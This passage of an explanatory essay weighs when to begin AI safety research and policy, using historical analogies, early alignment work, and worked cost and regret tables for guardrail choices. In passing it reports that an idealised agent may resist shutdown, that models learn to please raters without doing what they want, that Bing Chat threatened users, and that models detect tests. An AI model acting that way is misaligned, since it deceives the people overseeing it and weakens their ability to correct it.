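F(t) = 0.10 + 0.40 × (t − 5)/15, for t between 5 and 20.

Suppose also that preparation takes 10 years. People who start now finish in year 10 and are too late with probability F(10), or 23 percent. If they wait 5 years to start, they finish in year 15 and that probability rises to F(15), or 37 percent, even though the median arrival date is 20 years away. A distant median therefore does not justify delay by itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, similarly concluded that people should prefer earlier work, all else being equal, because they do not know when they will face each risk.

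Early work may be worth much less than later work. Suppose that only a fraction q of the work from the first 5 years is still useful once people know more about the design, and that all later work is useful. By year 5, a team that started now has done 5q years of useful work, so it finishes after 15 − 5q years. If q is one tenth, it finishes after 14.5 years and is too late with probability 35 percent. The first 5 years of work have reduced that probability by little more than one percentage point.

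The team's funders could instead save the money for 5 years and then pay for two teams over the following 5. If the work divided perfectly, the two teams would finish by year 10. Research rarely divides that well, and if the second team adds only a fraction s to the pace, they finish after 15 − 5s years.

Under these assumptions, waiting is better whenever s, the fraction by which a second team would raise the pace, is greater than q, the fraction of early work that would survive. If a second team would raise the pace by 50 percent and only 10 percent of early work would survive, those who wait finish after 12.5 years and have a 30 percent chance of being too late, compared with 35 percent for those who start now. If 60 percent of early work would survive, starting now is better.

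This is a stronger case for delay than either analogy. But it works only if somebody saves the money and spends it on safety later, which is not part of Ng's or LeCun's advice. It also assumes that the work starts in 5 years, whereas a workable design might not appear until shortly before the system does. If the design appeared 2 years before the system, the teams would have to do 10 years of work at five times the normal pace.

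### Ord on when to do which work

The philosopher Toby Ord considered the same trade-off in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) and called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". People see a distant threat poorly, so they may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, do something that others would have done anyway, or struggle with a problem that later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

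Ord still thought that some work, such as correcting a field's direction, training people or recruiting others, is more valuable early because its effects build up. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Such work is also useful whatever form the threat takes. His one reason for starting the research itself early was that some of it has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. This need for sequence keeps s low in the calculation above. But he was least sure about this reason, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

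He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on building up people and resources, and leaving most direct research until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or persuade other academics to take it seriously.

That decade ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most cited researchers, so he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Even if those dates are right, 14 to 24 years now remain. Researchers can also learn much more than they could in 2014, because they have AI agents to experiment on. Ord's reasoning was a good argument for postponing much technical research when he wrote, but it now favours doing it.

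### How jets became safe

LeCun is right that nobody in 1925 could have made a jet airliner safe, but some of his history is wrong. He wrote that no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic non-stop; John Alcock and Arthur Brown had done so in 1919. He set an earlier version of the analogy in 1930, and in January of that year the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet. So a design existed, although nobody ran such an engine until 1937.

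Much of what made jets safe existed before jets did. The US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, a year after LeCun's imaginary warning. The act introduced federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, and made officials responsible for investigating accidents. Governments had therefore been regulating aircraft for decades when the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952.

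In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens on each flight, until the metal cracked. They concluded that the cause of the crashes was fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, had studied fatigue in axles in the 1850s and 1860s. De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue, but on a fuselage it had already exposed to very high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to cracking.

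The Comet supports LeCun on the details, because no one could have found that weakness before the plane existed. But the investigators could diagnose it within months only because they already had a system for investigating crashes and knew about fatigue from research that long predated the design.

The Comet also illustrates the harm that can occur during gradual refinement. Thousands of passengers died while aviation became safe, as an editor's note in the TIME interview points out. Society could bear this because each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, explains why the size of the worst failure matters. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and new procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they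 only delay the disaster by about a month if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation.

LeCun believes that AI failures will stay small. He said in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24, that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The break-ins of 2026 fit this view, since the damage was limited and developers learned from it. They are weaker evidence about much more capable systems, for which he advises waiting.

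### Szilard's five years of preparation

The physicist Leo Szilard is the best-known person to have acted on a dangerous technology before it existed. Allan Dafoe and Russell use his story as a warning to sceptics in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than a day later, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit other atoms.

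But Szilard did not yet have a workable design. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the patent Szilard filed in 1934 depended on a reaction nobody knew to exist. Szilard had the wrong mechanism in mind and planned to start his experiments with the wrong elements. Scientists did not discover fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, until the end of 1938. Wellerstein thinks people who considered Szilard a crank in 1934 may have been justified, given what they knew.

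Szilard persuaded the British Admiralty to keep his patent secret in 1936, but MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of his efforts, concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. On this evidence, Ord was right to expect that most specific early work would be wasted.

The thinking behind the patent was more useful than the patent itself. According to Wellerstein, Szilard was better prepared than anyone else to understand the news of fission, because he had been considering the problem for five years. He quickly set up an experiment confirming that fission releases extra neutrons, and he persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back his results. His paper came out in the spring of 1939 and led several countries to start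 nuclear weapons programmes.

The first atomic bomb was still six years away, but the chance to keep the central fact secret had lasted only a few months. Anyone who waited for the discovery before thinking about secrecy would have had almost no time to act. Even Szilard failed to keep it secret, though he probably slowed the German programme somewhat. MIRI adds that this may not have mattered much, since the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Szilard's system for checking physics papers before publication developed into the secrecy rules of the Manhattan Project.

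One famous success is weak evidence of how often early action works, because people tend to forget the cranks who turned out to be wrong. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for cases in which people prepared about fifteen years ahead for a new kind of danger that most scientists dismissed. It listed four, and three of them were Szilard's. The short list could mean that early action usually fails or that people seldom try it.

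### Asilomar and the case for waiting

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 is better evidence for waiting. It dealt with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. After another scientist raised concerns, Berg decided not to put the result into living bacteria. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that worked with any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a halt to some kinds of experiment, and everyone complied. The conference then agreed on safety guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its funding.

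Scientists went from having an easy method to agreeing on guidelines in about two years, and Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead or studied its risks in advance. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because they had enough to do with what was already possible.

However, the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the guidelines would have prevented a real disaster. The guidelines did show signs of weakness. Bacteria developed so that they could not survive outside a laboratory were hardier than people believed, and several participants noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not.

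The scientists could stop work fairly easily because the field was small, depended heavily on one funder and had little commercial involvement. Berg thinks publicly funded scientists need to find common cause with the public before commercial interests get involved, but in AI they already are. Martin Rees, a British astronomer, suspects that more intense competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar harder to reach today. An AI developer that plans to wait for a design and then pause would need its competitors to pause too, and Asilomar offers little guidance on how to achieve that.

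### The fate of early alignment research

Some AI safety research is older than useful LLMs, so it now has a track record. The clearest success is learning from human preferences. In June 2017, the month the transformer appeared, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a good backflip.

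A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that matched these choices. It assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The robot then used reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model. It learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

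The method does not depend on the robot's design and works just as well with pairs of written answers. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a set of LLMs called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses these human ratings as an ordinary part of training LLMs. In Seoul, LeCun reassured his audience that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. Learning from human preferences is one of the main ways they do this, so he was relying partly on safety research that began before anyone had built a useful LLM.

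LeCun could fairly reply that Christiano and colleagues experimented on real systems, including programs that played Atari games, and did not theorise about superintelligence. Their method is also an incomplete safeguard, because a model can learn to please the people who rate it without doing what they want. And by making chatbots much more useful, the method probably sped up the spread of the technology it was supposed to make safer. Even so, the work was useful, whereas the claim that safety work must wait for a design implies that most of it should have been wasted.

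Research on idealised agents has been used much less. MIRI spent much of the 2010s on mathematical questions about machines that reason almost perfectly. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues considered a machine that has a shutdown button and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The machine has a reason to keep people away from the button if shutdown lowers its score, and a reason to get the button pressed if shutdown raises it. Making the score the same either way removes both reasons, but it also leaves the machine with no reason to keep the button working. They found no scoring rule that met all their conditions.

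*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, described a way for a machine to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, but the procedure is far too slow to use. Developers do not train LLMs with this result or with that of Soares and colleagues, who studied a kind of explicit scoring rule that LLMs do not have. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

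Defenders of this research say it was never meant to produce a blueprint. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people who want to reach the Moon but don't understand orbits. Their mathematicians study a cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth. No real rocket works like that, but people who can't solve this simple case have no hope of steering to the Moon. Defenders can add that it was useful in itself to discover how hard the shutdown problem is, and that the theory may fit later systems better than it fits LLMs. Grace notes that basic research on decision theory would be fairly valuable even if AI posed no risk.

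These are reasonable defences, but the cannonball is a good model because real rockets obey the same laws of motion. Nobody has shown that real AI systems will resemble the ideal agent as closely as rockets resemble the cannonball. And if the theory applies only to much stronger systems, its lack of use today can't count against it, and it is hard to say what evidence would. So far, a large share of the early work on learning from human preferences has survived, but almost none of the work on idealised agents has. This would have been hard to predict, which is a reason to fund several kinds of early research at modest cost.

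If LeCun is right about future designs, research on idealised agents could still be useful, because his cost-minimising system would resemble the machine in *Corrigibility* much more than an LLM does. In 2023 he offered the reassurance that AI will always run in a data centre with an off switch. Engineers building his system would have to decide what cost it should assign to someone using that switch, and they can work on that now.

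## Choosing guardrails when forecasts disagree

Legislators have the same timing problem as safety researchers, but a bad law does more harm than a wasted research project and is harder to abandon. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies have invested in it and the public has come to depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars worried a good deal about the dust cars raised from unpaved roads. A law against dust would not have prevented smog or traffic jams, and by the time those were obvious, millions of people lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

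*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version, which also said that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

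Bengio and his co-authors have had this trouble themselves. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had started to publish updates between editions. The 2026 edition, published in February with evidence up to December 2025, put the length of programming tasks that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour, but by the spring METR's figure for the best model was about six times as long. According to the same edition, AI systems could not yet cause a "loss of control", in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That may still be true, but officials who read the edition in February could not take into account the Hugging Face break-in, which happened five months later.

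More evidence may not end the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will ever reconcile the two camps' views of AI, and Sarma and colleagues at RAND think the dispute may last until events settle it. Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model used to estimate them. The usual advice is to look for a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many possible futures even though it may not be the best policy for any of them.

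### Regulating only present uses

Ng and LeCun want governments to regulate what AI does now. So does Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Casado wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

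Rules of this kind can respond to observed harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use this as a model for regulating new uses of AI as they appear. They also warn that early rules tend to lock in the wrong categories. A law that classed all AI in insurance as high-risk would cover a program that only reads scanned forms as well as one that decides people's claims. If legislators can misjudge products they can inspect, they will probably do worse with systems that nobody has built.

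The approach works when the first failures are small and people can correct them quickly, as in the flash crash. But doctors prescribed antibiotics too freely for decades, and some bacteria now resist almost all of them, which better prescribing today can't undo. The AI Futures Project lists antibiotic resistance, unaffordable housing and the US federal debt among the problems that people wish an earlier generation had dealt with. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early action against them is less likely to succeed, but argues that some basic precautions are still worth taking against a danger that may arrive in our children's lifetimes.

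### Restricting development or access

Governments could instead limit who may build or obtain powerful AI, or how fast anyone may develop it. They could require licences for training large models, control exports of chips, ban the release of open models, or agree on a slowdown by treaty. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and Anthropic has supported a coordinated slowdown. The main argument for these limits is that people can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone. If making AI safe takes longer than making it powerful, only a delay gives safety work time to catch up, and every other strategy needs that time too.

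Delaying AI systems means losing whatever good they would have done, and that loss is large if the danger turns out to be remote or imaginary. A restriction may also be impossible to enforce. In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives to develop AI are too strong for anyone to stop it, though governments can still steer it. Upadhyaya also writes that sufficiently capable AI systems start to resemble nuclear technology. That comparison weakens the claim about incentives, because governments had very strong reasons to want nuclear weapons, yet treaties and export controls have helped keep the number of countries that have them to nine. However, a computer program is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, so AI controls would probably be evaded more often.

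### Resilience and the case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people have access to powerful AI, and favour resilience instead. They take the term "resilience" from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm before anyone releases the technology. Liability makes someone pay for the harm afterwards. Resilience means preparing society to absorb a shock and keep working, whatever the shock is. Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience suits AI because people can rarely identify its risks before they use it.

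They sort the measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Meant to help in any future? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the means to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Yes |
| Direct defences | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Yes |
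| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | No |

Measures in the last group would help if AI remains an ordinary technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

Their case against nonproliferation has a practical part and a more fundamental one. The practical objection is that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. For example, if a dangerous model cost $1 billion to train and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $31 million after five years, and many more groups could afford it. Requiring a licence for billion-dollar training runs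 would keep the capability scarce for some years, but not permanently.

The more fundamental objection is that nonproliferation makes society fragile. If a few companies supply everyone's AI, a flaw in one model affects everything built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. Only those companies' employees could study the most advanced models closely. If a model leaked, nobody outside would have had time to prepare. Narayanan says in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, which share the essay's title, that nonproliferation makes shocks much more sudden.

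The AI Futures Project is surprised by the idea that governments would respond faster to a crisis if AI were out of their control. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also says that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. Most real proposals would regulate companies or have countries such as the United States and China slow down together. These proposals would limit the power of the leading companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

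Both sides have a good point, but about different dangers. Spreading the technology gives millions of potential victims better defences against criminals who misuse AI. This assumes AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect in cybersecurity but Bengio and colleagues consider uncertain. Wide access helps much less against misaligned AI systems, which do not do what their users want, because more copies of such a system add to the problem. As the AI Futures Project points out, a defender whose own AI is misaligned has no defence.

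Narayanan and Kapoor ask officials to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is a sensible test, and their first three groups of policies pass it reasonably well, but open release fails it. Open release could do serious harm if they are wrong about superintelligence, and officials couldn't reverse it because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A permanent licensing system would also fail the test if they are right that it makes society fragile. Recommending open release, even cautiously, therefore means betting on a forecast, as a ban would.

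Both groups also support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes the other group as perhaps 75 percent allies.

### Capacity that serves any timeline

Sarma and colleagues make a similar recommendation without taking a side on superintelligence. They start from the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much.

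One argument for preparing early is that being unready is riskier than starting too soon. If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and governments are unready, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators would improvise, and countries with better plans would pull ahead. If the change comes only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s would apparently have lost little, because the experts, testing facilities and monitoring it paid for early are useful anyway.

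Critics of early precautions point out that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules can also burden small companies more than large ones, obstruct open-source developers and hold back the use of AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The argument for precaution also has no clear limit, since anyone can defend one more precaution, however expensive, by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

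The two sides are mostly describing different policies. Preparing too much does little harm if it means hiring experts and building laboratories, but much more if it means banning products. The argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much is therefore a good reason to build capacity, but it does not automatically justify restrictions.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. They recommend that governments invest now in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from a method unlike today's. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while governments would have to believe it is distant for waiting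 to see what happens to jobs to make sense. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to state such assumptions openly and revisit them.

The right time to act also differs between fields. One view is that security policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. Policy on jobs can respond to observed changes in wages and employment, but measures such as retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments would have to start on them before many people lost their jobs.

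The weakness of this strategy is that it needs time. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines, and note that some laboratory leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They conclude that governments should start now and favour what they can do quickly. That is good advice, but starting now would still not be enough if, for example, an agency needed three years to recruit its experts and a crisis came in two.

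### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Building capacity would give officials better evidence, but people disagree about how much evidence officials need before acting. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (September 2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues, argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. It also called for more research on the risks and more openness about how companies design and develop AI.

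Their statement appeared during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed the bill. It took them to mean that laws should not address such risks until more was known.

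Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to postponing rules that would produce it. They argue that today's evidence is skewed, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot for searching the web, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Anthropic did publish the experiments it ran after its 2026 break-ins, and they show how much such a report can add, because they changed the company's own view of the cause. But Anthropic published them by choice, and another company might not.

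A lack of past disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke up on its tenth launch in 1986. If each launch had a 28 percent chance of failure, nine successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The flights alone could not have ruled out a risk that high, so engineers needed other evidence, such as how the seals behaved in cold weather, to know something was wrong.

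Casper and colleagues add that industries have long delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They cite a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had ties to companies that the statement did not list. A note added in October 2024 said several signatories had other affiliations but did not name those affiliations. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong, and many people who warn about AI also have careers or funding that depend on the warning.

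Their most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on an ingredient in food. Process regulation covers how they do it, like a requirement to print nutritional information on the label. Poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner.

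Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of the second kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. Most of the measures require companies to write things down, because lawyers commonly advise them against recording dangers in documents that could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues found that, as of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute.

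Small companies can absorb the cost of unnecessary paperwork much less easily than large ones, so it is too hasty to call that cost practically negligible. Compulsory tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a clean report might reassure officials about a dangerous system. Still, a government can drop a useless reporting rule fairly easily, which makes it the sort of reversible decision Collingridge recommended.

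The two sides have since moved closer together. In July 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt officials to look for ways to get evidence faster. Narayanan was a co-author, and he and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies". Few people in this debate would now defend simply waiting for research.

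There is no settled way to choose guardrails if the evidence is still poor when a decision is due. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for proof where the harm could be severe. It proposes working on some risks now and leaving others until there is more evidence. This plan assumes that AI will usually improve without large jumps as long as computing power and other inputs grow steadily. But the paper also says that the overall pace may accelerate, which could leave less time between good evidence of a danger and the danger itself.

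### A worked example

A simple table can show when it makes sense to build capacity instead of waiting or restricting. The numbers are invented and represent total loss in arbitrary units, including both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss. "AGI" here means AI capable enough for the disputed safeguards to matter, and "near" means within a few years.

| Policy | Cost if AGI is near | Cost if AGI is far | Largest regret |
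|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Restrict | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Build capacity | 35 | 5 | 15 |

Let p be the probability that AGI is near. The expected costs are

wait: 100p

restrict: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p

build capacity: 35p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 30p.

Building capacity costs less than waiting if 5 + 30p is below 100p, meaning p is above about 7 percent. It costs less than restricting if 5 + 30p is below 30 − 10p, meaning p is below about 62 percent. Two officials who put the chance at 10 percent and 60 percent should therefore both choose to build capacity, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

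Officials who refuse to give any probability can use regret instead. The regret of a policy is the difference between its cost and the cost of the policy that would have been best in the future that occurs. If AGI is near, the best policy is restriction, at a cost of 20, and building capacity has a regret of 15. If AGI is far, the best policy is waiting, at a cost of 0, and building capacity has a regret of 5. The largest regret for building capacity is therefore 15, the lowest of the three policies, so officials who want to minimise their largest regret would choose it. Officials who follow a more pessimistic rule, and look only at the highest possible cost, would choose restriction, because it never costs more than 30. Someone still has to use judgement to choose between these rules.

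Now suppose AGI arrives so soon that the new experts and laboratories can do little. Building capacity then costs 70 in the near case instead of 35. Its expected cost becomes 5 + 65p, which is the lowest of the policies only when p is between about 14 and 33 percent. Its largest regret rises to 50, so restriction is now the choice under the regret rule.

The choice between building capacity and restriction depends on how likely officials are to react in time. Suppose that in the near case, building capacity leads to a loss of 25 if officials use what they learn in time, and 100 if they don't. The expected loss is then 35 if they have an 87 percent chance of reacting in time, and 70 if they have a 40 percent chance. Under the regret rule, building capacity is the better choice only if that chance is above two thirds. Testing laboratories raise the chance only if somebody has the authority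 to act on a bad result.

The other numbers also matter, and people in this debate would dispute them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restriction makes society more fragile, so they would presumably put its cost in the near case well above 20. Supporters of restriction might say that a well-designed treaty would cost less than 30 if AGI turned out to be far away. The next table shows how such changes affect the result.

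| Changed assumption | Capacity has the lowest expected cost when p is between | Policy with the smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% and 62% | Build capacity |
| Capacity costs 70 if AGI is near | 14% and 33% | Restrict |
| Capacity costs 70 and restriction 60 if AGI is near | 14% and 71% | Build capacity |
| Restriction costs 10 if AGI is far | 7% and 25% | Restrict |

In the third row, building capacity is a good choice, even though there is little time to use it, only because restriction works badly too. Two officials with the same forecast could reasonably choose different policies because they disagree about whether restrictions work. Arguments over the date of AGI tend to hide this disagreement, although there is more evidence about whether restrictions work than about when AGI will arrive, for example from the history of export controls.

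The first table also gives a rough value for better evidence. With p at 30 percent, the best policy is to build capacity, at an expected cost of 14. If officials could find out for certain before choosing whether AGI was near, they would restrict in the near case and wait in the far case, for an expected cost of 6. Perfect evidence would therefore be worth up to 8 units. If capacity costs 70 in the near case, the same evidence is worth 18.5. This supports the evidence-seeking rules that both sides now favour, provided the evidence arrives while officials still have a choice.

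### Whether policy can ignore the forecast

Taken literally, the National Science and Technology Council's same-policies argument of 2016 is false in the example, because waiting is best if AGI is far and restricting is best if it is near. A weaker claim, that one policy is a good choice across a wide range of opinions about when AGI will arrive, is true with the original costs. The Council's own programme, which included research on long-term risks and a plan to watch for milestones, was also largely a way of building capacity.

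That defence was stronger in 2016 than it is now. On the Council's long timeline, the government would have had plenty of time to use whatever capacity it built. A shorter forecast raises the probability that AGI is near and reduces the chance of reacting in time, and both changes favour restriction. With the original costs, an official who puts p at 40 percent should build capacity, at an expected cost of 17 against 26 for restriction. If there is too little time to use the capacity, the expected cost of building it rises to 31 and restriction becomes the better choice. Policymakers can therefore largely ignore the forecast while nearly everyone agrees that AGI is distant, but not when many people think it could be a few years away.

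Officials can combine rows of the table or move between them. They could build capacity now while also drafting the restrictions they might need, deciding who would have the power to impose them, and negotiating with other countries about adopting them together. Most of this work would waste little time or money if AGI is far away. If AGI is near, it could save the months a legislature would otherwise spend arguing about what to do, making it more likely that a warning leads to action in time.

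## What a rule can be tied to when future systems are unknown

Officials who draft a restriction have to decide which systems it would cover and what would trigger it. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a stronger safeguard into force. Nobody can observe "dangerous general-purpose AI" directly, so a rule has to use a proxy, something easier to observe that usually accompanies it. Lawmakers and companies have mostly used five proxies, and each involves a guess about systems that do not exist yet.

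| Rule tied to | What it assumes | How it fails | How officials revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Dangerous systems take more computation than harmless ones | Better methods need less | Change the number |
| Measured capability | Tests reveal the dangerous ability | The test is too easy or too noisy, or the model underperforms | Write new tests |
| The system's use | Harm depends on the job the system does | Harm occurs during development, or the system has no fixed job | Add uses to a list |
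| The developer's size or spending | Only rich companies can build dangerous systems | A small company builds one | Change the figure |
| Reported incidents | Early failures are small, and someone reports them | The first failure is a disaster, or the definition leaves it out | Widen the definition |

### How lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Its main advantage as a basis for rules is that a developer knows the number roughly before training starts, so legal duties can begin before anyone knows what the model can do. Large amounts are also hard to hide because they require so many chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26, so a developer might use 25,000 of them for four months.

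The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when the best-known leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold covered few models besides the largest of the day.

The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about larger training runs. No publicly known model had reached that size, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, California's legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and they kept it in the bill's successor. No one has shown that models become dangerous at either figure.

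Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws could face a federal challenge. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order from President Trump telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". In Europe, the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine their developers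 a year later.

### Leading models below the threshold

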